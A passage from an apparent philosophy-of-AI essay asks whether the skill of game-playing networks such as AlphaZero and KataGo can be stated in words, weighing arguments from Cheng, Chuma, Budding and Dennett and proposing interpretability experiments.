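The two quantities are continuous and depend on each other, yet two short formulas describe them completely. Substituting the second into the first gives a = 12 + 0.1a, so the best angle is about 13.3 degrees and the best depth about 6.7 millimetres. A list of separate cases would be hopeless, because five such quantities with 100 settings each would need 100⁵, or ten billion, entries. But language can also state general laws, as physicists often do for coupled quantities.

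A network on a digital computer isn't continuous in the relevant sense. Each weight and activation has a limited number of digits, and the computer processes them by following explicit instructions. Cheng concedes that a thick enough manual could in theory describe Cook Ding's skill, but says that writing one is impossible in practice. This is hard to reconcile with the later claim that the obstacle is one of principle.

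Cheng also offers a proof by contradiction. If people could explain a language model completely, they could write the explanation as a set of rules. Those rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program from the 1980s whose developers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that a complete explanation is impossible. Cheng mistakenly treats the expert systems that people managed to build as if they were all the possible rule systems. Their weakness shows that interviewing specialists produced poor rules, but a better or much longer set might do more.

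Gödel's incompleteness theorem doesn't support the further argument that a language model could not fully explain itself. The theorem limits what certain formal systems can prove about arithmetic. It doesn't prevent a system from describing itself, and programmers have written many short programs that print their own complete code.

### What people have already put into words

Cheng's title equates the valuable part of a skill with the part that can't be explained, which is a stronger claim than that some skill resists explanation. AlphaZero's training contradicts the stronger claim. Kramnik attributed one of its large early gains in strength mainly to a better grasp of what the pieces are worth, which any beginner's chess book explains.

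The later attempts to extract knowledge also had some success. Language models wrote descriptions that helped people solve puzzles, and BinProp found general ideas that distinguish winning positions from losing ones. These methods left much unexplained, but anyone who claims that such knowledge cannot, even in principle, be put into words has to explain their partial success.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, provide similar evidence about people. They gave GPT-4o short conversations in which a child makes a mistake in mathematics and a tutor, either a novice or an expert teacher, replies. The model had to write down the steps the experts use to decide what to say. For comparison, they used a three-step method that an earlier team had developed by interviewing experts.

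Cho and colleagues then recruited 500 people who had never tutored mathematics, divided them into five groups and had them reply to children's mistakes. They analysed the replies of 456, after excluding those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check. One group had no guidance, and each of the others had a different set of instructions. The gap between novices and experts was smaller with the instructions that GPT-4o had derived from the conversations than with those from the interviews. GPT-4o also rated the quality of the replies, so it may have favoured its own style. They checked its ratings against those of experienced tutors and report that the findings held for models from other companies.

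If the result is right, the experts had only limited access to some of what guided them, and an outsider could put it into words by studying what they did. The same could be true of a self-play agent, which can produce an unlimited number of games to study. But tutoring is an easier case, because GPT-4o had been trained on a great deal of text about teaching before it was given the conversations. That text might contain no suitable words for an idea that only AlphaZero has learned.

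### Knowledge that disappears when someone states it

Chuma and colleagues suggest a different reason knowledge could be hard to state. They call knowledge contingently tacit if a new kind of question would reveal it. For example, AlphaGo's search recorded the future positions it considered, so someone could have asked for the record without changing how the program played. They call knowledge regime-bound if stating it requires running the system in a way that removes the knowledge. Polanyi gave the example of a pianist whose playing falters when he focuses on his fingers.

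Their exact example is a computer memory that two of the four authors' company sells in a hardware version. The memory stores who taught whom among historical scholars, and it can follow chains from teacher to student. At each step it has a confidence slightly below 1, because stored records sometimes collide, and it multiplies these confidences along the chain:

confidence in a chain of n steps = cⁿ

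With c = 0.997, a chain of 5 steps scores 0.985 and a chain of 50 steps scores 0.86, so the memory favours short chains. If the memory repairs every collision to make each step exact, c becomes 1 and every chain scores 1, so it no longer favours short ones.

The knowledge in this example can still be put into words. "The memory prefers short chains" is a complete and usable description, and Chuma and colleagues accept that an outside observer can state the law even though the memory cannot. The example also does not transfer easily to a network like Leela's, because researchers can record every activation while the network chooses a move without changing the move. Attention disturbs a pianist because the pianist has to play and observe at once. Chuma and colleagues leave open whether AlphaGo's judgements could be stated in some other way.

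### Too long or impossible

A trained network's file describes it exactly, but the 109 million weights of the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied would fill about 145,000 pages, at four digits per weight and 3,000 characters per page. The serious version of the claim that a network's knowledge cannot be stated is therefore that no short description is accurate enough to be useful.

Cheng supports part of this claim by citing a theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong for some inputs. But people use such explanations every day. For example, "a rook is worth more than a bishop" is wrong in many positions, but a beginner who learns it still plays better. The theorem rules out a description that is both short and perfect, but it doesn't establish how good a short one can be.

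Budding notes that a structure with no description in everyday language may have one in a technical vocabulary. If chess players coined a word for one of AlphaZero's concepts, a description that now takes a page might take a sentence. An idea that cannot be expressed today could therefore become expressible without any change in the network.

Researchers could measure how much of the skill can be expressed by giving players descriptions of increasing length. Suppose players who learn 10 general principles from KataGo gain 50 Elo points, those who learn 100 gain 150, and those who learn 1,000 gain 250. The knowledge would then be expressible, but only in a long description, and the limit would be how much a person can learn. If the gain stopped at 50 points however many principles players learned, and better methods of extracting principles did not increase it, that would be evidence that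 part of the skill cannot be expressed. The evidence would never be conclusive, because somebody might later find better words.

### Whether "knows" is literally true

All of this assumes that it makes sense to say a network knows something. There is little agreement on that, as a long online debate about Go shows. One participant challenged the others to learn everything that KataGo, the best Go program at the time, knows about Go. Someone who succeeded could say, without testing it, how the program would respond to an opponent who copies its moves, and could write a new program that plays the same way without copying the weights.

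Some of those who replied took the word "knows" literally. One was confident that the best programs know who is likely to win in many typical positions, and whether a given move kills a group. On this realist view, the network has inner states that carry information about the board, can be true or false, and cause its moves. Davies's requirements suit a realist because they specify what such a state would have to do. Budding is more cautious, and treats the structure as real but leaves open whether it counts as knowledge in any stronger sense.

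Another participant proposed defining the challenge as predicting KataGo's moves, measured by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability someone gives each move and the outcome (1 if the move is played, 0 if not). A person who gives 80% to the move that KataGo plays and 20% to another scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08, and a perfect predictor scores 0. The proposal needed a rule against running a second copy of KataGo, which would score 0 even if nobody understood its moves.

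Prediction is central to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view. In what he called the intentional stance, we treat something as a rational agent, give it the beliefs and goals it ought to have, and work out what it will do. One of his standard examples was a chess computer. Its opponent does better to assume that it wants to win and has seen the threat to its queen than to trace the electricity in its circuits. Dennett also told of a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This predicted the program's play well, although the idea was not written anywhere in its code.

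For Dennett, to have a belief is to be reliably predictable in this way. He didn't regard beliefs as mere fictions, because the patterns that make the predictions succeed are real, but he did not require each belief to have its own structure inside the system. On this view, two programs that would play alike in every possible position would have the same beliefs, even if one program's moves had a common cause and the other looked up each move in a gigantic table. Davies would credit only the first program with tacit knowledge.

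KataGo's weakness shows how attributions of knowledge or belief can be tested. If KataGo knew that a group without liberties dies, we would expect it to defend its ring of stones, and it doesn't. Attributing to it the belief that the ring has plenty of liberties does predict its behavior, including its confidence that it will win. If Wu's hypothesis about counting round the ring is right, this belief also corresponds to something inside the network.

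The sceptics in the debate denied that a Go program knows how to play. One argued that it has only a process, and that a game it once lost may leave only a slightly different weight. The same participant said that people don't know how to move their arms either, because if they did, they could build an arm. This standard is too high, since it implies that a champion cyclist doesn't know how to ride.

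Philosophers have a better argument for skill without knowledge. Budding reports that beliefs are normally available for many purposes, while a tacit rule of grammar helps a speaker only with sentences. Speakers may not even have the concepts needed to state the rule. A Go player who knows that a group is dead can use that fact to choose a move, count the score, decide whether to resign, or warn a student. If the information in KataGo affected only its choice of move, calling it a skill would be more accurate. KataGo's failure to adjust its predictions when the superko rule changes is evidence for that description in one narrow area.

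To help decide between these views, researchers could look for a concept vector in KataGo that represents the number of liberties a group has, then change the activations so that the network represents too few. A player who undercounted the liberties would defend the group, expect a worse result and lower the estimated score. If KataGo's policy, value estimate and score estimate all changed accordingly in many different positions, that would strongly support the realist view. If only the policy changed, the information would look more like part of a skill. If no such vector existed, but attributing beliefs about liberties still predicted KataGo's play better than any other description of similar length, Dennett's view would fit best.
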